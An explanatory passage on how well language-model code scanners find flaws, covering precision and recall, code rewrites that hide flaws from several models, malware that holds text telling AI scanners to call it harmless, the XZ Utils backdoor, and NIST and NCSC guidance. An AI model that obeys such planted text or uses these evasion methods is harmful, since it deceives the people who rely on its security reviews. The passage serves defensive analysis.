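Anthropic's 94.2% is a precision, 6,009 / (6,009 + 367). If the models had missed 1,000 flaws in the same code, their recall would be about 86%. If they had missed 60,000, it would be about 9%, but the recorded counts would be the same. When a rewrite hides a flaw that the models would otherwise have found, the flaw is missing from those counts and nobody notices. Lbath and colleagues measured precision because the flaws that a system misses in real software are unknown.

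A second scanner can give a rough estimate of M. If two scanners find n₁ and n₂ flaws, m of them are the same, and the scanners succeed independently, the total number of flaws is about

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose one scanner finds 60 flaws and the other finds 50, with 30 found by both. The estimated total is 100 flaws, and since the two have found 80 between them, about 20 remain. If an attacker has hidden 40 more flaws from both scanners, none of the three counts changes, so the estimate is still 100. The method fails because it assumes the scanners miss flaws independently, and a rewrite that transfers from one model to another makes both miss the same flaw.

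Lbath and colleagues found that, where the age of the code is known, severe flaws at least ten years old were reported 6 to 11 times as often per month in late 2026 as in 2025. Earlier tools and reviewers had missed all of these flaws. The count leaves out missed flaws that nobody has found yet, and most of the flaws it includes were probably accidents rather than attempts to fool a model.

Benchmarks can measure recall because researchers know where the flaws are. Anthropic reports that language models now find over 85% of the flaws in CyberGym, up from under 20% at the start of 2025. But nobody had tried to hide those flaws, and the agents tested by Zhu and colleagues found far fewer once the surrounding code had changed.

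### Code written to mislead a scanner

Attackers' known attempts to fool automated tools are much cruder than a transformation search. In June 2025, the security company Check Point described a malware sample containing text that told language models to report it as harmless. The text did not fool either of the two models Check Point tried. Later that year, Koi Security reported a malicious JavaScript package containing a similar message addressed to AI scanners. These cases show that some attackers expect a language model to read their code, but they don't show that the trick works.

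A more serious case, which involved no machine learning, was the backdoor that an engineer discovered in 2024 in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most Linux systems. The contributor who planted it had hidden the malicious code in what looked like test files. An attacker in a trusted position can also change the checks instead of searching for code that passes them. This contributor had persuaded a public fuzzing service to turn off a feature for the project, which probably made the service less likely to expose the backdoor.

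There seems to be no public case of anyone using a transformation search to get a vulnerability past a learned detector, or to frame another programmer. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a successful attack would leave a clean scan and ordinary-looking code. Even if someone later found the flaw, the code would not show how many other versions the attacker had tried.

### Coding evidence in real investigations

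Investigators do use similarities between programs, but the best-known examples concern shared code rather than personal habits such as naming or loop style. In 2018, an FBI affidavit against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, linked the WannaCry ransomware to earlier malware partly through a table of data that both contained. Such a match suggests that the people behind the two programs had access to the same code, but it doesn't identify an individual, because anyone with a copy could reuse the table. No well-documented prosecution seems to have relied on a closed-world attribution model like those in the attack experiments.

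The clearest case of planted evidence is Olympic Destroyer, malware that disrupted computer systems at the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. One of its files contained a "Rich header", a record of the tools used to build a program. The header exactly matched one in malware by Lazarus, a North Korean group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky noticed that it described a much older compiler than the one that had built the file. They concluded that somebody had copied the header to frame Lazarus. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

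The case shows that a capable attacker had a motive to plant false evidence and did so. It doesn't show that anyone has imitated a programmer's style in a real attack, because the planted evidence was build information in a compiled program. Kaspersky could expose the forgery because the header contradicted the rest of the file. An imitation of coding style may contain no such contradiction, since a `while` loop is equally valid whoever writes it.

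### Official guidance

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that lists evasion as one of the main classes. NIST identifies three kinds of defence that have proved most resilient: adversarial training, adding random noise to the input and averaging the answers, and proving mathematically that small changes to the input can't alter an answer. It warns that all three reduce accuracy and take more computing time. The taxonomy covers machine learning in general and sets no standard for when a code scanner is reliable enough to use.

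NIST's 2022 Secure Software Development Framework lists reviewing source code and testing the running program as separate tasks, so a project that follows it would not depend on a model's reading of the code alone. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and advised organisations to limit the damage a misled model can do. Where a model reviews code, this would be a reason to still require a person's approval.

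A 2018 guide from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence lists malware as one of five kinds of evidence for attributing a cyberattack, along with the attacker's working habits, infrastructure, intent and information from outside sources. It describes working habits as the most important because they are harder to change than technical tools. The guide concerns attacks by states and criminal groups, so it doesn't address whether a model can identify the author of a source file.

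Lbath and colleagues, three of whom work at NIST, also give advice, though their paper is not official guidance. They assessed 15 proposed defences and found the best evidence for measures that don't depend on detecting every flaw, such as memory-safe programming languages and dividing software into isolated parts. None of their sources had tested any of the defences against an attacker who uses language models.
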